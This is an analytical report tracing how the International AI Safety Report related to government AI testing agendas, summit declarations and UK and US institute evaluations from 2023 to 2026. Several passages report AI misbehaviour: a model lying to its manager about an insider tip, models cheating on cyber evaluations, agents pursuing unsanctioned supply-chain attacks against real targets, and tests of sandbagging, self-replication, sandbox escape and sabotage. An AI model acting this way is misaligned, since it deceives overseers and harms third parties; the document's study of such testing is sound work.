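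The 2026 edition covers present harms such as fraud, non-consensual sexual images and unreliable advice. The objection that it neglects present harms is stronger for bias, where people who already face discrimination may bear much of the harm, and for concentrated power, which Bengio himself thinks gets too little attention. In Transformer's launch interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he mentioned companies that could use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and politicians who could use it against their opponents. He was complaining about "the media and people in general", and did not criticise the report. Still, the 2026 edition has no section on market concentration, although the previous one did.

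The best argument for a narrow scope is that it leaves more room to analyze the remaining risks. Each additional subject needs writers and reviewers who know its literature. Bengio and colleagues added forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios with the OECD to the 2026 edition, and gave each section its own account of recent changes, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers. Policymakers lose little when the report leaves out privacy or the environment if other bodies review the research on those subjects.

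Readers may mistake a narrow report for a complete one. Bengio and colleagues state that their chapter on risks is not an exhaustive survey, yet the Transformer article describes the edition as covering "the full range of risks" from general-purpose AI. An official who made the same mistake might conclude from the lack of a section on bias that bias had become less important.

The other drawback depends on what the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers. The panel published its preliminary report five months after the safety report had narrowed its scope, and it already covers concentrated power and the global divide in some detail. Its treatment of the environment is short so far, but a planned separate brief could make up for that. The panel has not announced a brief on copyright, so the 2025 edition remains the more detailed source on that risk, although its evidence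 is now almost two years old.

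## What was tested before the first report

Governments and AI companies had chosen several subjects for testing before the interim edition appeared in May 2024. Official documents from 2023 repeatedly list biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control, and the UK institute had already run tests on all of these. The report therefore cannot have prompted the first tests on these subjects, although it may have influenced later ones.

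### The lists of 2023 and early 2024

In July 2023, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. They promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to red-team their major new models and to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems
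- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The list did not include persuasion or disinformation. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model released by then.

The AI company Anthropic concentrated on fewer dangers. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework (a developer's published document on which severe risks it tracks and what it does about them). The policy covered two sources of catastrophe: people who deliberately misuse a model, for example to create bioweapons, and models that act autonomously against their designers' intentions. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes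 and that would not have happened without it. A biased hiring system would hardly meet this definition, even if it treated many applicants unfairly.

*Frontier AI*, the discussion paper that the UK government released before the Bletchley summit, covered more risks. Its section on misuse deals with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and its section on societal harms deals with unreliable information, labour market disruption and bias. Under loss of control, the paper discusses manipulation, hacking and autonomous replication as abilities that a system could use to reduce human control. In an annex, the government thanked more than 50 experts who contributed between April and September 2023, so this work began before the White House published its list.

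President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These were large, widely applicable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Biden also told the Department of Energy to develop tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others, and the Department of Commerce to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

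*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, groups risks under the general headings of misuse and control. Within these, the governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They called the need to address bias and privacy critically important too, but in a separate passage about AI in general. The UK government had planned this emphasis. According to its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control, while other bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on other harms. The declaration's short list therefore reflects the purpose of one meeting rather than a ranking of all the risks from AI.

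The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for the new institute's early tests. "Dual-use capabilities" included help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, persuasion and disinformation. "Societal impacts" included psychological effects, privacy harms and biased outputs. The other two were the strength of safeguards and loss of control. Loss of control included the ability to deceive operators, replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene. The government expected the list to grow.

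By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had narrowed its work on misuse to chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks. It kept societal impacts and safeguards, and renamed loss of control "autonomous systems", a category that now also included the ability to persuade people. It said it chose risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had its own experts or suitable partners.

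The table compares the government documents with the interim edition. For the executive order, it covers only the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

| Date | Document | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy or loss of control | Persuasion or disinformation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Yes | Yes | Self-replication | No | Yes |
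| October 2023 | UK government discussion paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2023 | Executive order in the Federal Register | Yes | Yes | Evasion of control | No | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, UK government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disinformation | In the passage on AI in general |
| November 2023 | UK government plan for the institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| February 2024 | AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Persuasion | Earlier study only |
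| May 2024 | Interim edition, Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The first tests

Some testing had already taken place by the Bletchley summit. The AI Safety Institute described several projects that it and its partners had prepared for the summit.

For cyberattacks, the institute worked with the security company Trail of Bits. Its experts divided an attack into stages and each stage into small tasks, such as finding a software flaw or copying data out of a network. They then compared how well language models and experts performed each task. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. This conclusion rested on the experts' judgement, because the study had no comparison group of people working without a model.

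For biology, the institute asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The questions tested knowledge, and a model that answers them correctly may still be of little use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work.

Two demonstrations were about autonomy. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, told an agent to steal the login details of a university student who had volunteered. The agent planned a phishing attack and, in one instance, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had a model manage a fictional company's share portfolio. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal, pressured it to make money, and gave it an insider tip. The model bought the shares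 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked about the tip.

The institute also tested for bias. It asked a model to recommend careers to invented teenagers who differed in sex or in their parents' occupations. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

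The institute said that the summit demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluations. They are weak evidence of how dangerous the models were, but much better evidence that testers took up these subjects before governments agreed, on the second day of the summit, to support the scientific report.

More systematic testing followed while Bengio's team was writing the report. In *Third progress report* (2024), Hogarth, the institute's chair, announced on 5 February that it had hired 23 technical researchers, and he mentioned the newly published principles for writing the scientific report. By early 2024, the institute had tested a frontier model before its release, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In April, it tested publicly available models for cyber capabilities, chemical and biological knowledge,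 autonomy, and the strength of their safeguards.

The institute ran the April tests the month before the interim edition came out, on subjects it had announced in February. The tests were therefore not a response to the report, although the institute published the headline results about a week after it.

### Three explanations for the match

All five subjects in the table were on the lists before the report was commissioned on 2 November 2023, so the report cannot be their origin. The White House list was more than three months old by then and already included biological and chemical risks, cyber capabilities, self-replication and bias. The UK discussion paper had added disinformation.

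They do not rule out that the report influenced testing on subjects it was early to cover. The interim edition has sections on the environment and copyright, which appear in none of the earlier lists in the table. An effect would be easier to find for copyright, because a tester can check whether a model reproduces long passages from a protected book, whereas questioning a model reveals little about its environmental impact. In October 2024, the AI Safety Institute still had the same areas of work as in February, and copyright was not one of them. That counts slightly against an influence, but the interim edition had been out for only five months, which is not long to add a new kind of test.

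The influence could also have run from the testers to the report. When the UK government announced Bengio's appointment as Chair in November 2023, it wrote that it expected research by the AI Safety Institute, which hosted his secretariat, to "inform the Report". The institute reported in May 2024 that Bengio also sat on its External Advisory Board. That seat gave him a chance both to learn what the testers considered urgent and to advise them, so it does not show which way the influence ran.

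The institute's priorities do not explain the report's whole list of risks. The institute left disinformation out of its misuse work in February 2024, but three months later the interim edition included a full section on it under malicious use. The report also covered labour markets and several other subjects that the institute had not made priorities. The testers' results may well have affected what the writers said about biology or hacking.

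Both lists more likely descend from earlier work by overlapping groups of people. If so, the agenda and the report should both resemble an older document, with some contributors or wording in common. The October discussion paper fits. The AI Safety Institute introduced its agenda by recalling the paper's "three key risk areas", which it listed as misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. It said it had since revised the priorities in discussions with industry and academia. Among the report's contributors, Bengio and three of his senior advisers had reviewed the paper. The interim edition also has the paper's heading "Dual use science risks", in addition to the shared heading on cross-cutting risk factors. It covers disinformation, bias and labour markets too, a selection closer to the paper than to the institute's narrower agenda.

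The paper's reviewers may not have chosen its subjects. The UK government says the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration" and that the paper does not represent their views. The civil servants who wrote it also had other sources. The same release included a separate report on security risks that drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

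The US and British governments may also have arrived at the same priorities independently. Governments worried about biological weapons and hacking long before chatbots existed, and they have agencies that specialise in both. Two groups of officials who had never met could easily have put these risks at the top of their lists, so the agreement between the US and British lists is only weak evidence that they came from a common circle of people.

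Officials would be less likely to think of self-replication independently. The idea that a model might copy itself and resist attempts to stop it is a typical worry of AI safety researchers. It appears in the White House commitments, the UK discussion paper, and both the November and February plans for the institute. This suggests that the governments were listening to some of the same people, or at least reading the same research.

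The report's writers may have been influenced by the testers, or both groups may have drawn on a common source. The dates cannot fully settle which, because the testing agenda would be older than the report in either case. Both explanations could also be true, since the writers could have taken most of their subjects from the discussion of 2023 and then relied on testers for the evidence. The wording and the broader selection of risks favour the common source as the explanation for the list itself.

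### How the report could still have mattered

The International AI Safety Report did not originate this list of risks, but it may have helped to keep it in use. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had contained a definition that singled out weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Nine days later, the UK government published the first full edition of the report, which has a section on each of these subjects. An official who wanted to defend a testing programme could then cite a recent international review of the evidence instead of the order.

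However, the programmes had other reasons to continue. By May 2024, the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had released Inspect, its software for running tests. An institute that has hired biologists and security specialists has a strong incentive to keep testing for biological and cyber risks, with or without a report. If it tests for the same risks for years, that alone is not evidence that the report kept them on its list.

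The report may also have affected how testers approached subjects they had already chosen. Biden's order gave the Department of Commerce 270 days to launch its work on benchmarks, which put the deadline in late July 2024, about ten weeks after the interim edition. The order had already told officials to look at cybersecurity and biosecurity, but they could still have used the report's review of testing methods.

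The report could have had more effect in countries that had no institute in 2023. The governments of 30 countries nominated experts to the interim edition's advisory panel, and many of those governments had much less testing experience than the UK. The report gave new institutes a list of risks with the evidence for each. But they could also have taken biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy from the UK institute's agenda, which had been public since February 2024. If a new institute adopted something specific to the report, such as its definitions or a subject like copyright that the earlier lists had left out, that would be stronger evidence of the report's influence.

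## How summits and governments used the report

The interim edition came out in May 2024, the same month as the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May, so the Seoul agreements were the first that could refer to its findings. Summits in Paris and New Delhi each followed within weeks of a full edition. A government can mention the report in an agreement without adopting anything from it. Adopting the report's three categories would suggest closer use, although a ministry can also borrow vocabulary for plans it already has. Neither mentioning the report nor adopting its categories would show that a government decided to test something it would otherwise have ignored.

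### Seoul, May 2024

The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration on the first day. In it they named several international efforts, including the OECD's AI principles and a UN resolution, but not the report. The omission means little, because the same leaders also agreed to an annex on the science of AI safety, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). There they said they meant to draw on the report and similar assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate".

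No later summit declaration gives the report as large a role. But the leaders stated only an intention, cited the report as one example of a useful assessment, and left each government to decide when it was appropriate to use it. They were also writing about policy in general, and testing is a small part of that.

The leaders dealt with testing separately. The full text, in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), suggests that countries might share evaluations or develop them jointly. The leaders also intended to set priorities together and develop an international network for this work. An official could reasonably have used the report to set those priorities, but the statement did not call for this.

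On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed to a longer statement. They credited the interim edition with helping to build a shared understanding of the risks and looked forward to the final version before the next summit, in France. They also described two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks: giving non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or self-replicating without permission.

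The ministers probably did not take these two subjects from the interim edition, although it covers both. They left out cyberattacks, which have their own section in the interim edition and appeared in the main official lists of 2023. Their phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" also resembles wording in the British government's November 2023 plan for its institute, which covered models that replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene. The UK co-chaired the Seoul summit, so its officials had an obvious opportunity to introduce this wording.

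The ministers also organised risks differently, asking how severe a harm could be, while the report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. When they mentioned causes, they wrote of "misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The ministers discussed energy use and workers' skills under the heading of innovation, and did not call them systemic risks.

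The ministerial statement does not mention cyberattacks, although the UK institute had tested models for cyber capabilities only a month earlier. A subject's absence from such a statement therefore does not show that institutes are not testing for it.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the ministers were the first to agree to develop shared risk thresholds. A threshold is the level at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. They suggested looking at a model's capabilities and tendencies, its safeguards, how people might misuse it, and how many people it reaches. They hoped to have proposals before the summit in France. They also planned for their safety institutes to share evaluation datasets and work together on safety testing guidelines.

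This is the closest governments came to a joint testing programme in any summit declaration, but it was still a plan, with no budget or schedule of tests.

### The companies' promises

AI developers made firmer promises in Seoul. Sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, including before release, and to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the developers agreed not to build or release a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

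The developers did not mention the report or list any risk domains. They left themselves free to choose which dangers to test for, although they agreed that "trusted actors", such as their home governments, should have a say in the thresholds. They also promised to take account of the science on identifying AI risks. The report would certainly count as such science, but a company could keep this promise without reading it.

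The commitments are still stronger for some risks than for others. The developers promised to assess severe risks and red-team their models for them, but for societal risks they promised only to prioritise research. A company that tested its model for help with weapons and paid for a study of AI's effects on employment would have kept both promises. If developers later tested heavily for weapons risks and little for social harms, these commitments could be part of the reason, whatever the report said about either.

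The UK government added more developers to the signatories listed in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened.

### Paris, February 2025

The report's first full edition appeared twelve days before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The ministers in Seoul had said they were looking forward to it, but the governments that signed the Paris statement did not mention the report. They instead named the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which did not exist yet. They also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement does not commit anyone to testing and contains no risk thresholds, although the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals for thresholds ready by then.

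In the copy of the statement published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission set out priorities that include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, making AI sustainable, and making its effect on labour markets a good one. The first full edition of the report had sections on all four subjects under systemic risks, its third category, so the statement might appear to borrow from that category.

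However, the overlap is weak evidence that the signatories borrowed from the report. They did not use the term "systemic risks", and they treated most of these subjects as goals for economic and social development. They referred to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to earlier work by UNESCO and the African Union, among others. Digital divides had also come up at the Seoul summit. Governments had many reasons besides the report to discuss jobs and inequality at a summit on AI.

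The signatories' response to two of these subjects matters more for judging the report's influence. They welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy impact, and recognised the need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. An observatory collects data, such as how much electricity data centres use, and doesn't test models. So if the report's chapter on systemic risks influenced governments, some of the effect may be in work like this, which a search of testing programmes would miss. Nothing in the Paris statement indicates that the report was the reason for either step.

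### New Delhi, February 2026

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. India's minister for information technology wrote a foreword for it. But the declaration that governments endorsed at the summit does not mention the report or name any risk domains to test.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven pillars, including skills, energy efficiency, access to AI resources and the trustworthiness of AI systems. On security and trust, the endorsers recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and a new platform, the Trusted AI Commons, which collects tools, best practices and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that anyone can adapt. The platform could help a country with little experience of testing, but the declaration does not specify what that country should test for,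 or whether it should test at all.

Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’*, an article based on agency reports, found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP that the commitments were "not completely insignificant" and that he hoped countries would build on them to develop binding ones. The summit also produced two voluntary Frontier AI Impact Commitments, separate from the declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

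The summits had changed considerably since Bletchley. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in their organising theme from "AI safety" towards the spread of AI and its benefits for development. TIME observed that the New Delhi summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host's AI industry as a venue for diplomacy.

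By contrast, the report narrowed over the same period, and its 2026 edition has no sections on the environment or the global divide. Swissinfo lists multilingual translation, threats to employment and the energy consumption of data centres among the hot topics in New Delhi. Of these, only employment has its own section in the new edition. The previous year's edition has more evidence on the environmental effects of data centres.

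The hosts' plans for the summits are a better explanation than the report's narrower scope for why governments left it out of their declarations. France and India both wanted to discuss what AI could do for economies, and a review of dangers, however broad, is an awkward reference for that purpose. The narrower scope cannot explain the omission, because governments had already left the report out in Paris, when the latest edition still covered most of their priorities.

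### Preparations for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, set the theme and priorities in August 2026, according to its *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the summit will address AI as a source of prosperity and the conditions for its safe and responsible use. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, adds that the framework should leave room for new developments. The page mentions neither the report nor any subject for testing.

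Digital Watch's *Welcome address* summarises a speech in which a Swiss speaker offered to host a summit in Switzerland and gave the International AI Safety Report as an example of a shared evidence base. This is only a mention, but it shows that people around a summit can know the report even when the official announcement omits it.

Consultations for the summit suggest some demand for what the report could offer. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions. Many of the submissions called for approaches to risk classification and safety evaluation that would make one country's assessments usable in another. Several respondents proposed that the summit produce red-teaming protocols and evaluation benchmarks. The report's three categories could serve as a classification, though countries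 would first have to agree on how to assign cases that fit two of them.

Contributors to the consultation were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no way to put them into practice. The five priorities with the broadest support were trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy and adoption, human rights and humanitarian questions, and help for smaller states. Tests for dangerous capabilities did not top the list. Some roundtable participants wanted less "risk rhetoric" and more attention to resilience and good practice.

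The table compares the summit texts. None of them uses the report's three categories.

| Date | Text | The report | Risk domains for testing | Promises about testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | No mention | None | General support for safety institutes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Statement of Intent | A guide for policy, "where appropriate" | None | Possible joint evaluations |
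| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Notes the interim edition | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight | A plan for shared testing guidelines |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No mention | None, only "severe risks" | Developers will assess their models |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | No mention | None | None |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | No mention | None | A voluntary platform with benchmarks |
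| August 2026 | BAKOM page on the Geneva summit | No mention | None | None |

### The United States and the other absentees

The US government supported all the official Seoul texts in 2024, including the annex that names the report, and a Commerce Department official sat on the interim edition's Expert Advisory Panel. The government did not sign the Paris statement in 2025 and had no nominee on the panel for the 2026 edition.

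The United States did not immediately explain its decision in Paris, Reuters reported at the time. The panel's 2026 membership list shows who took part but includes no reasons for others' absence. The closest thing to an explanation came at the New Delhi summit, where White House adviser Michael Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Swissinfo.

This may be why the United States had no nominee, but it doesn't fit very well, because the report makes no policy recommendations and binds nobody, and panel members only comment on drafts. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which Brookings takes as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes formal structures for governing AI. An advisory panel for a scientific review looks much more like voluntary cooperation. The reason could be more specific, such as a dislike of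 the report's subject, or it could be that nobody in the new administration thought the panel worth an official's time.

Britain did not sign in Paris either. A spokesperson for the prime minister said Britain would join only initiatives in the national interest, according to Reuters. But the British government had published the first full edition less than two weeks earlier, and its institute hosts the report's secretariat. Refusing to sign a summit declaration therefore does not show that a government lacks support for the report.

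The empty American seat on the panel could still reduce the report's influence on testing, because panel members are supposed to share the findings in their own countries and no US official now has that task. However, several American companies that build and test the most capable models reviewed the 2026 edition before publication.

China agreed to support the report at Bletchley and is not among the countries listed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but it signed in Paris. Of the summits after Bletchley, only New Delhi produced a declaration that both China and the United States supported, and its text has almost nothing specific on risks. Getting 87 countries and two international organisations to agree probably made the text less specific, though the Indian hosts' interest in development would have had the same effect.

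Support for the report outside the declarations has been steadier. The panel had nominees from 30 countries for the interim edition and 29 for the 2026 edition. Australia's industry department announced the Second Key Update on its website in 2025. These governments apparently consider the report worth an expert's time or a public notice, which is more support than most of them have given it at summits since Seoul.

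Governments can also cite a newer scientific body, the UN panel, which presented its preliminary report in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, described the report as an evidence base on which governments can build policy. A future summit might well cite the panel instead of the International AI Safety Report. The panel's report cites the 2026 edition of the safety report, so a finding from that edition could still reach officials through the panel, but a search for the safety report's name would not detect it.

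### What the wording of a declaration can show

A declaration records what many governments were willing to accept, which may differ a great deal from what any one of them thinks or does. Early in the preparations for the Swiss summit, Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador working on it, advised contributors to consider the potential opponents and likelihood of success of each political outcome. His advice appears in the consultation document from GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation, in which several respondents also wanted to begin with subjects on which a broad coalition could agree and leave the divisive ones for later. Negotiators taking this approach could drop a reference to the report even if most delegations liked it.

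The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text, dated 10 February 2026. It is nearly identical to the final version and doesn't mention the report, so negotiators didn't remove a reference in the last days before the summit, though an earlier draft could have contained one. The report's second full edition had also been public for only a week, which left little time to work its findings into a nearly finished text.

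The Seoul Statement of Intent shows that ten governments and the EU knew of the report and thought it suitable as a guide, but not that any of them used it as one. Evidence of that would have to come from documents closer to the decisions about what to test, such as a ministry's instructions to its safety institute or a budget request that explains why a new subject needs testing. The institutes' plans and test records are more likely to contain this evidence, because the Seoul ministers left the testing guidelines to the institutes.

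## What government institutes test

UK AISI has published its testing priorities several times since 2023, so readers can see what it added and removed as new editions of the report came out. Its first list included biased outputs. By May 2025, the institute had changed its name, removed bias from the list, and made crime and the effects of widespread AI use on society separate domains.

### From "Safety" to "Security" in the UK

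In February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the defence trade association ADS, attributes the new name to the institute's focus on serious AI risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, this team would also look at how AI is used to make child sexual abuse images.

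The new team was not necessarily a response to the report, although the first full edition had come out about two weeks earlier and included a section on fake content that harms individuals. Two weeks is very little time to agree on a joint team with the Home Office, which also had its own reasons to worry about fraud and child abuse. However, the institute hosts the report's secretariat and may have known what was in the drafts.

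In UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, the institute listed six risk domains:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning the misuse of systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, which might act harmfully without meaningful human oversight
- societal resilience, which covers risks from wide deployment
- human influence, which covers manipulation, persuasion and deception

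The list had grown, although the word "security" suggests a narrower programme than before. Persuasion, which had been part of the work on autonomous systems in February 2024, now belonged to a separate domain that also covered people's emotional bonds with chatbots. The institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. It planned to collect data on how businesses and individuals use AI, and to model risks such as overreliance, failures in critical infrastructure and disruption of the labour market. Bias, which the institute had tested for in 2023, was the clearest omission from the six domains.

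UK AISI chooses what to research mainly by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the risk much worse, and whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to work on solutions. A biased hiring tool fits the second and third criteria poorly, because quite simple software can discriminate and many universities can study the problem.

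### Results from the first two years

*Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) summarises UK AISI's tests of more than 30 AI systems since November 2023. Before the report, the institute had mostly shared its results with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The cyber tests consist of tasks of varying difficulty. By late 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A model the institute tested in 2025 was the first to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

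For chemistry and biology, the institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and gave them to experts, most of whom had PhDs. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models scored up to 60% higher. Question sets have the weakness already noted for the 2023 microbiology test, so the institute also asked models to write laboratory protocols and troubleshoot experiments that had gone wrong. Models were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting. They still struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, because they sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order.

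The tests for loss of control measure abilities a system would need to escape supervision. In one set of tasks, a model has to acquire computing power, for example by passing a bank's identity checks and buying time from a cloud provider, and then copy itself to the new machines. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in 2025 succeeded over 60% of the time. The tasks are simplified, and to replicate in the real world a model would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. D'Cruz and colleagues think current models are unlikely to manage that.

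UK AISI also searched for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. Models can do this when told to. The institute used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests and found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming unprompted. This is moderately reassuring, but the monitor could only catch models that wrote down their intentions.

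The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, with large differences between risk domains. For one model, experts took about ten minutes to find a method that reliably bypassed its refusals of non-biological requests, and five hours to find one for biological requests. D'Cruz and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into each defence.

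The persuasion studies used people instead of automated scoring. Participants gave their opinion on a political issue before and after discussing it with a model. Larger models changed more minds, but training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In separate work, including a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters and two randomised trials, the institute has so far found no sign that using AI to learn about politics led people to believe more misinformation.

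D'Cruz and colleagues report that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. They chose societal effects closely tied to progress in AI capabilities and left out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". Two months later, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped the environment as a topic and limited its scope to the frontier of AI capabilities for similar reasons. If one influenced the other, the dates don't suggest that the influence came from the report, since UK AISI had already written in May 2025 that it would study "the most serious emerging risks from AI". But "emerging risks" is a common phrase, and the people involved were in regular contact.

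### Hacking and unsanctioned attacks in 2026

Between January and late October 2026, UK AISI published at least eight posts on how well models hack and two on chemistry and biology. These counts overstate the difference in effort, because the institute keeps most of its dual-use science work confidential.

Many of the new cyber tests use a simulated computer network, in which a model must carry out a whole attack rather than a single step. The institute tested seven models on two such networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better than its predecessors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks. In December 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In spring 2026, it found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models were ahead of the earlier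 trend.

UK AISI also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap matters for safeguards because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals.

Two findings make all of these scores harder to interpret. The institute detected models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that models solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a test with a low computing limit may underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

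During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on the software or suppliers that a target relies on). On 28 September, it published a test of the same kind of behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this time entirely in simulation. It found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

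The Astra test involves hacking, but it belongs under malfunctions in the report's scheme because nobody had authorised the model's attacks. Other tests that year also examined what agents do against their operators' wishes. The institute released a benchmark for whether agents can escape the closed environments testers run them in, and tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

The institute's work on human influence in 2026 included a study of how the wording of a question affects sycophancy and a benchmark, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. On 2 February, the day before the report's second full edition came out, the institute published a pilot study of how much AI models increase workers' productivity on common tasks. The new edition cannot have prompted that study, though the two earlier editions, which also discussed labour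 markets, could have. The government's Future of Work Unit was involved in the publication, which suggests that the subject came from the government's own interest in employment.

### Testing in the United States

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

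CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes the centre, CAISI, as a unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models and helps test them before deployment. CAISI also has a diplomatic task. NIST (2026), its parent standards institute, wrote in February that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, the international group of institutes.

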